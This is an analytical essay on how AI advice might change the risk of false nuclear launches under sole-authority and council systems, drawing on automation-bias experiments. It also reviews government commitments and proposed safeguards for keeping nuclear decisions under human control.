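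Three people with AI still launch on fewer false alarms than one person with AI, so this result doesn't favour sole authority. In this model, a unanimity rule never leads to more false launches than a single member would. Shared errors make a council behave more like one person, so it is more likely to launch on a false alarm but also more likely to respond to a real attack. If each authoriser wrongly refuses to respond 5 per cent of the time, raising c from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the chance that at least one of the three blocks the response from 13.3 to 6.9 per cent, even if nobody has become better at recognising an attack.

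The result depends heavily on how independent the authorisers were before they received AI advice. If they already shared half their errors, three of them would launch on 5.1 per cent of false alarms without AI and 4.0 per cent with it, so AI would make the council safer. With these inputs, AI does harm only if c starts below about 0.4. It may well start higher, since people on an emergency call mostly look at the same warning data. Losing independence is therefore most worrying for a council whose members have separate sources of information, and it is unclear whether any nuclear-armed state has such a council.

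Experiments with groups suggest that the effect is real, but they don't show how large it would be. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), 93 individuals and 92 groups of two or three predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. Everyone saw the prediction of an algorithm that some American courts have used. When the algorithm was wrong, individuals gave the same wrong answer 53 per cent of the time and groups did so 68 per cent of the time. Groups were also less likely to reject a correct prediction, and overall they were about as accurate as individuals.

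Some groups used the algorithm to settle disagreements. They had to reach an answer, whereas a council that requires unanimity can fail to agree, in which case there is no launch. The 68 per cent figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for such a council, but it may be more accurate for one that decides by majority.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The automated aid gave six wrong instructions, and participants followed 3.25 of them on average. Having a second person made no significant difference. But only one member of each pair could press the buttons, and the other had multiplication problems to solve, so the second student was more like a distracted adviser than an authoriser with a veto.

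To estimate p and c properly, researchers could test serving officers and officials separately on the same simulated false alarms, with and without AI, and count how often their errors coincided. The comparison without AI is essential. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree unusually often just because some questions are hard, and the same is true of people. For example, a false alarm that looks exactly like an attack might fool everyone even without AI.

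The European Leadership Network (2026), a London think tank, has built a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with AI inputs and used it in a workshop with military advisers, behavioural scientists and technologists. The organisers wanted to provoke reflection, so they did not measure error rates, but a larger controlled version of the exercise could measure them.

### Minutes gained and lost

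Faster analysis could help a council more than a single leader. A leader can decide in a minute, but a council first has to assemble. If nine members each spoke for a minute, they would need nine minutes, two more than a president has in Blair's timeline. Saving three minutes would give a president more time to think, but a council might not be able to meet without them.

This works only if slow analysis causes the delay. AI might interpret the satellite data sooner, but the ground radars would still not confirm an attack until ten to fifteen minutes after launch. An early and confident assessment could tempt a leader to decide before the radars had reported. A sole decider could do that, whereas under a unanimity rule one cautious member could insist on waiting.

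Any time AI saves also has to be left for discussion. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, wants AI to create time for informed decisions, but warns that states may instead race to automate and respond faster. That would hurt a council first, because many proposed rules for several authorisers let the leader act alone when the others cannot be reached in time. The shorter the time, the more often that exception would apply, and a multi-step system could turn into sole authority without any change in the law.

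A president considering first use usually has plenty of time, with or without AI. Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that sole authority has "little benefit" when time is not critical. He thinks procedures should at least require the president to consult a wide range of advisers and agencies before such a decision. If AI did give leaders more time during an attack, his argument would also apply to some cases of retaliation.

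### Advisers who might have objected

Under sole authority, advisers and the officers who carry out the order are the only people likely to make a leader reconsider. If software takes over the advisers' work, the leader loses most of that chance to hear disagreement. In a multi-step system, the other authorisers can still refuse, whether people or software brief them. In this respect, the same AI system could do more damage under sole authority.

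The difference between one decider and several is smaller than it looks, because authorisers need reasons to refuse. A finance minister may ask for more time after hearing a colonel doubt a radar reading, but is less likely to do so after reading a fluent AI summary that omits those doubts.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, who use nuclear early warning as one of their cases, argue that AI decision support can leave human authority formally intact while time pressure, limited attention and opaque software reduce people's influence on decisions. An adviser could keep their place in the process but have only forty seconds to challenge a machine assessment that everyone else had already read.

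In the reoffending experiment, people who correctly overruled the algorithm were slightly more confident if they had decided in a group (4.1 on a five-point scale) than if they had decided alone (3.8). This is a modest reason to keep other people in the room with a sole decider, even if those people have no veto.

The harm from losing human advisers also depends on what they would have done. Many would say nothing on the president's call unless asked, and some might be more aggressive than the president. Replacing a silent or belligerent adviser with software might do little harm, or even some good, but it would be much worse to lose the only person who knows that a satellite system is new and unreliable.

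### Keeping authorisers independent

Each authoriser could have a different AI system. Higgins suggests a related precaution, running several algorithms trained on different data. Using different systems need not mean accepting worse ones, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. A government could test for such disagreements and choose systems that show them.

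Buying AI models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The two had no publicly stated connection.

The same paper simulated a job market in which firms used randomly chosen models to rank applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen independently. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error, but the example shows that extra deciders may add little when their tools agree.

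*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This measure probably overstates the correlation because it subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast. Even two forecasters who made unrelated guesses close to 50 per cent would appear to have strongly correlated errors. The result therefore probably gives less support than it seems to for the invented figure of 0.8 for c, which equals the correlation between two authorisers' errors in the shared-error model.

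People who use similar models also do not necessarily copy their mistakes. Spiro tested whether forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, shifted towards the models' errors after ChatGPT launched, and found no shift beyond what new information explained. The study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users as a group were also much more accurate than the models, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement, and more reason than a minister looking at missile data would have.

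Consulting more AI systems can also put pressure on people to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that people may give in to the majority of their advisers. If five of six AI systems reported an attack, an authoriser might find the count persuasive even though all five had used the same faulty satellite data.

An AI system can argue against launching without risking a career. Human devil's advocates may damage their standing with colleagues, and they are often unconvincing because they do not believe what they are arguing. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studies an AI devil's advocate in groups whose members have unequal power, as is normal around a head of government.

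Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested four versions of an LLM devil's advocate on the reoffending task. The most successful version, which challenged the AI's recommendation and replied to group members, helped groups tell good AI advice from bad. Versions that challenged the group's majority view had no significant effect. But the groups that performed best rated their own performance and teamwork lowest, so leaders might dislike the version that helped them most.

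The improvement came mainly on defendants similar to those in the recommending system's training data. That system was right 66 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent on a kind of defendant the researchers had deliberately left out of its training. A real nuclear attack would be unlike anything in the training data, so the evidence for the method is weakest for that situation, when a leader would most need it to work.

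An advocate that objects to every launch may also lose its influence. Conlon and Schwardmann think users allow for the slant they expect from a chatbot, and authorisers would probably do the same with an automatic objection. To keep its influence, the advocate would need to find something specific, such as a radar that should have detected the missiles by now but has not.

**Access to the raw data.** Higgins also wants decision-makers to be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources. That is sensible, but Skitka's students could already do this, using gauges and a map they knew were always accurate, and they still followed more than half of the wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or training them to check made no difference. Training that explained the typical errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

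Most heads of government could not interpret raw infrared data, so it might work better for each authoriser to have a technical adviser who looks at the sensor readings and records a judgement before seeing the AI's assessment. This is an inference from the experiments and would need testing. The arrangement would also take time that a country with little warning of an attack might not have.

### When AI becomes an unofficial authoriser

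No public law requires an AI system's agreement for a nuclear order, but that agreement could become necessary in practice if nobody were willing to launch without it. A sole-authority system would then have a second authoriser. This would reduce false launches if the AI and the leader tended to make different mistakes. It would also give an enemy a reason to deceive or disable the AI so that it failed to report a real attack.

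The opposite habit is more dangerous. If nobody will refuse once the AI has reported an attack, its report replaces the human authorisers' judgement. A council of nine could still vote, but in the model c would be close to one, and the council would be about as likely to launch by mistake as the AI was to report a false attack. Whoever had set the system's alarm threshold, perhaps years earlier, might then have more influence over the decision than any minister on the council.

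The Federation of American Scientists warns that deference to AI can turn the person who makes the final decision into someone who merely observes decisions generated by AI. Published work does not describe this shift in terms of authorisation, so calling such a system an unofficial authoriser goes a step further and is an inference.

People can defer completely to an aid, but most probably do not. In Skitka's first experiment, 23 per cent of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions.

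A government could test for this problem in exercises by giving officials false AI assessments and counting how often they overrule them. It should also examine when officers have to justify their decisions. If they must explain in writing why they doubted the system but not why they agreed with it, most will learn to agree.

### What this means for particular states

The American president is closest to the single decider in the model and would benefit directly from more accurate advice. But officers filter alarms before a president hears of them, as they did in 1979. If an alarm had to convince two officers and then the president, the table's row for three people who must agree would also describe the United States, and AI that all three relied on would raise false launches from 1.1 to 4.0 per cent. The officers judge whether an attack is real and have no authority over the launch, but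 a false alarm still has to get past them. A system of sole authority can therefore also lose independent checks when officers and the president rely on the same AI, even though the law does not mention those checks.

In Russia, the effect of AI advice depends on whether the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff can block an order. Saltini and colleagues classify Russia, like the United States, as having a single decision-maker. Even if the minister and the chief can veto an order, they probably get their warnings from the same source as the president, so all three may already share many errors.

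In Russia, too, the effect of an AI error depends on the kind of error. If the Soviet procedure still applies, the defence minister could block a first strike that an AI system had recommended, but a false AI warning that triggered the "missile attack" signal would bypass this safeguard.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* states that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorise a nuclear launch. It also argues that AI will probably not matter much, because militaries are not spending their AI budgets on nuclear decisions. If Xi decides alone, the effect of AI depends mainly on whether it improves his judgement or replaces people who might have questioned it. After the purges, officers in acting or unconfirmed posts may find it safer to pass on a machine's assessment than to offer their own, though there is no public evidence of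 this.

If the commission has to agree, its two remaining members match the two-person row, where AI advice raises false launches from 1.9 to 4.1 per cent. The increase would probably be smaller in their case, because the calculation assumes that Xi and the general he has just promoted were largely independent before the AI advice.

Pakistan's council has nine votes, but its members get most of their information about events from one source, a joint military headquarters. Saltini and colleagues call the Strategic Plans Division, part of that headquarters, the authority on nuclear matters both in law and in practice. The law gives that authority to the council, but they may be right about the practice if the division controls what council members see.

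AI could make Pakistan's council safer in two ways. If the members already share most of their errors, a more accurate common picture would help all of them. A separate system for the civilian ministers could also give them a source of information they now lack. If the members have to be unanimous, each errs on 10 per cent of false alarms, and they share 90 per cent of those errors, they would launch on about 9 per cent of false alarms. Reducing the shared portion to 50 per cent would cut this to about 5 per cent without making any member more accurate. The military would have to allow the ministers such a system, and its sensors would also need to be separate.

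Shared errors could have the opposite of their usual effect in North Korea. If Kim delegated authority to three commanders and any one of them could launch, a single mistaken commander would be enough, so it would be dangerous for them to make different mistakes. In the table, shared AI advice cuts the rate of false launches under this rule from 25.4 to 6.9 per cent. Even if the commanders became no more accurate, sharing 80 per cent of their errors would reduce the rate to 13.4 per cent. But a shared mistake could lead all three to fire at once, making the mistaken attack larger.

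There is no public evidence that Kim has delegated this authority or that his commanders have AI advice. The benefit would also be least certain in the situation delegation is meant for, because a commander cut off from the capital would probably be cut off from a central AI system too.

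## Promises of human control and what they require under each system

Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Most of these promises address machines that could launch weapons by themselves. They do much less about AI advice, which leaves the decision with people but can shape what they believe.

### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) repeats this wording but attributes it only to France and Britain. The word "informing" makes this promise broader than the later ones because it covers the people who interpret a warning and brief the leader.

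In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome the same statement from Russia and China, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argued that China had little reason to agree, since the United States had already made the promise on its own.

China agreed a few months later, on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The wording comes from the White House summary of their meeting, not a treaty. It covers the decision but not the information used to make it.

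In section 1638 of the American defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Congress stated that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Positive" presumably means that somebody has to act before the order can go ahead, so silence would not be enough. The section covers the steps after the president has decided, when officers transmit the order and crews turn keys. It is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. Members of both parties had also introduced a bill to prevent launches by AI, according to The Diplomat.

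The General Assembly's resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, is the broadest text. It demands "human control and oversight" over all nuclear command, control and communications. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The General Assembly cannot bind states on such matters.

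### Russia, India and Pakistan

All nuclear weapons states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS. Some of them had already made similar promises, so not voting for it is poor evidence that a government wants machines to launch its weapons. The United States voted against the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation had objected to a companion resolution on military AI in general because it might lead to centralised global control over the technology.

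Russia opposed both resolutions. The General Assembly's text mentions human-control statements by China, the United States, France and Britain, but none by Russia. Russia could probably accept the wording Biden and Xi used without changing its system. Its law gives the decision to the president, and even Perimetr, as far as outsiders know, leaves the launch to officers in a bunker. Its refusal to join therefore seems to be more about diplomacy than plans for an automatic launch, though Russian secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

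India and Pakistan are also missing from the General Assembly's list of statements. Both have official rules that give the decision to a council of people, which implies a promise of human control, but the rules date from 2003 and 2010 and do not cover AI advice. RSIS's account of the vote on resolution 80/23 may not cover India and Pakistan, because it refers to "nuclear weapons states" and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises only five: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If RSIS means all nine states that have the weapons, both countries withheld their support.

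The resolution has the same ambiguity. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea could argue that its request for published policies is addressed only to the five, although its demand for human control has no such limit.

The companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Neither India nor Pakistan is on the United Nations' list of states that opposed it or abstained, so each either voted in favour or did not vote. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, attributes the limits of resolution 80/23 to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

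### Where talks stand in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and that year's NPT review conference ended without an agreed document. Perry World House nevertheless thinks agreements on AI in nuclear systems may be easier to reach than agreements on other nuclear or AI questions.

The United States and China have made the most progress. When Xi visited the White House in September, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the agreement in almost identical words, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese summary of the meeting, which Lonergan quotes, added that "AI must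 be kept under human control".

In November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

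The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It also shows little sign of growing into a wider agreement soon. Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same gathering, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

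Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that day. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. Russia is therefore due to join talks on nuclear risks that may not cover AI, while the talks that do cover it include only the United States and China. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

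### What "human control" leaves open

Suppose an AI system reports an incoming attack and recommends one of the prepared strikes. The leader spends two minutes reading the recommendation and approves it. Officers authenticate the order, and crews turn their keys.

| Text | Status | What it requires of people | Does the two-minute approval satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Political commitment | Control of actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Only if people also controlled the steps that informed the leader |
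| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Summary of a meeting | Control of the decision | Yes |
| American defence act, fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in a law | Positive actions to execute the president's decision | Yes |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Non-binding resolution | Control and oversight of the command system | Probably, since the text does not define "oversight" |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Bessent's account of a meeting | Involvement in military decisions | Yes |

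The 2022 promise is the hardest to satisfy, but an officer who glanced at the AI's assessment before passing it on might still count as human "involvement".

Only the American law specifies that the decision it protects is the president's. "Sovereign decisions" in the 2022 text presumably means decisions by a national leadership. The 2024 wording requires only a human, so a submarine commander acting on a letter of last resort would satisfy it, as would a North Korean general to whom Kim Jong Un had delegated his authority. A state can therefore promise human control and still delegate launch authority widely in advance.

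None of the texts specifies how many people must agree. In Bessent's account, "a human being" is enough. Had India signed these commitments, it could abolish its Political Council and give the whole decision to the prime minister without breaking any of them. An obvious diplomatic reason for leaving the number out is that the United States, Britain and France could not have promised to require two authorisers without changing their own systems.

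The texts also leave open what the leader must know. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders relied on AI-generated assessments, or if AI shortened the time to decide so much that they had to rely on it to keep up. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). That description covers the whole command and doesn't show that AI shapes a launch decision. But a government can make AI integral to its analysis without breaking a promise that covers only the final decision.

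There is no minimum time either, and a useful one would be hard to write, because two minutes could be plenty for a leader who has followed a crisis for days and already knows the options, while ten could be too little for someone who has just woken up. A better test is whether the leader could do something other than approve, such as ask a question of an officer who has seen the sensor data and get an answer before the deadline.

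Each member of a council has to meet this test. If nine members shared two minutes, each would get about 13 seconds. They would all have approved the order, but hardly any could have examined it. If only the chair could question the officers, the other members would rely on the chair's judgement as well as the AI's advice.

The vague promises still have some value because they rule out a system that launches entirely by itself and give officials a reason to object if someone proposes one. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) proposes that future talks define the level and degree of human control and set red lines for how much AI, and which types, states put into nuclear systems. The red lines would help with AI advice, because a limit on the type of AI used in a briefing applies even if a human makes the final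 decision.

### Safeguards beyond a promise

**Fail-safe reviews.** The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behave as designed and that testing can validate them. With AI, both assumptions may be wrong. The organisation also warns that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand the models, so a useful review team would need both kinds of expert.

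Under sole authority, reviewers could trace each statement in the leader's briefing to its source and look for AI output that nobody had checked. In a multi-step system, they would also need to find out whether the authorisers' briefings came from the same software. Making the review "independent" may be the hardest part. In Pakistan, for example, reviewers would have to examine the Strategic Plans Division, which also controls access to most of the evidence they would need.

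The Federation of American Scientists proposes a standard set of tests to assess the risks of AI in the American nuclear enterprise. Testers would measure how often a system invents false information, using data similar to what it would process in service. They would watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure, and attack the software to see how the system and its operators respond. The tests would be stricter for warning and decision support than for work such as modelling how warheads age.

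This is the most concrete of the proposals, but it is hard to apply to a sole decider. Suppose a president rejected every false AI warning in 30 exercises. A person who accepts one false warning in ten would still make no mistakes in 30 exercises about 4 per cent of the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1 per cent with similar confidence would take roughly 300 exercises, which no president will do. The tests would therefore mostly measure how well the staff perform.

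Testers would have to give all the authorisers the same warnings, because individual error rates would not show how often several of them made the same mistake.

Another weakness is that Strategic Command, which wants to use the AI, would help carry out the assessments. Its operational knowledge is necessary, but an outside reviewer of the kind the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants would have less reason to approve a system that was already behind schedule.

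*AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the Arms Control Association's journal in November 2026, argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Higgins had already suggested some measures that would count as such safeguards: warning systems should still work if the AI fails or becomes unavailable, and governments should publicly define their AI terms and publish their doctrines on AI and nuclear weapons.

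An agreement could also require that, before any launch decision, each authoriser hear from an officer who has examined the sensor data without AI. Keeping a manual system ready requires practising with it. If officers used it only when the AI broke down, they would be out of practice and slow, and the delay would most affect a council that needed time to meet.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls for a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control, and for technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak that could also block a leader's own order would in effect be another authoriser, so governments would probably accept only firebreaks limited to actions by software. In a multi-step system, such a firebreak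 could stop software from registering an authoriser's consent unless that person acts.

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. The American and Chinese experts worry that one country's AI system might disrupt the other's nuclear command network or carry out a military cyberattack. The other government might then have minutes to decide whether it was under attack, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The experts urge both governments to prepare for this, building on the principle Biden and Xi endorsed, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

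The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on the following week would suit this scenario. A message that the other side's software had malfunctioned would give a sole decider information that did not come from their own AI. If several people had to authorise a launch, they would all need to receive the message, because otherwise the official who answered the call could control what the rest knew. A warning can also fail to reach the people who need it, as in 1995, when Norway's advance notice of a rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. A government that really was attacking could also falsely claim a malfunction.

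### Whether another state could check

| Proposal | With one decider | With several | What another state could verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe review (Nuclear Threat Initiative) | Trace AI output in the leader's briefing | Also look for sources the authorisers share | That a review took place, if the government publishes evidence of it |
| Risk assessment framework (Federation of American Scientists) | Test the staff, and the leader if possible | Test everyone on the same false warnings | Published test methods, but hardly the results |
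| Operational safeguards (Arms Control Association, Higgins) | A human check of the sensor data before the decision | Separate checks for different authorisers | Published doctrine, but not what happens in a crisis |
| Firebreaks (Arms Control Association) | Block actions by software | Also stop software from registering consent | Very little, because the code is secret and can change overnight |
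| Preparing for AI incidents (Brookings) | A warning from the other side | The same warning for every authoriser | Whether the other side answers, but not whether it is telling the truth |

The table applies the proposals to the two kinds of system, and most of the details are inferences from them.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that countries may have no means of verifying human control of each other's nuclear weapons. Inspectors under New START could count missiles and launchers, but they could not have checked how long a president would deliberate or whether a minister felt free to refuse. A government that opened its command software to inspectors would also show a rival how to attack it, and a state with a multi-step system that revealed exactly who had to agree would show a rival whom to target.

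Lonergan therefore treats the American and Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. The arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanism and would not restrain either country's AI. This seems the right standard for most of the proposals. A state could adopt fail-safe reviews and better tests even if no rival did the same, because it benefits from catching errors in its own warning system.

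Kimball also wants states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. A rival could observe some of this change, for instance by using satellites to see that a country kept its warheads away from its missiles. It could not observe the change on submarines on patrol, and a country could put its weapons back on alert in a crisis. But while the change lasted, it would give a sole decider more time to question AI advice and a council more time to meet.
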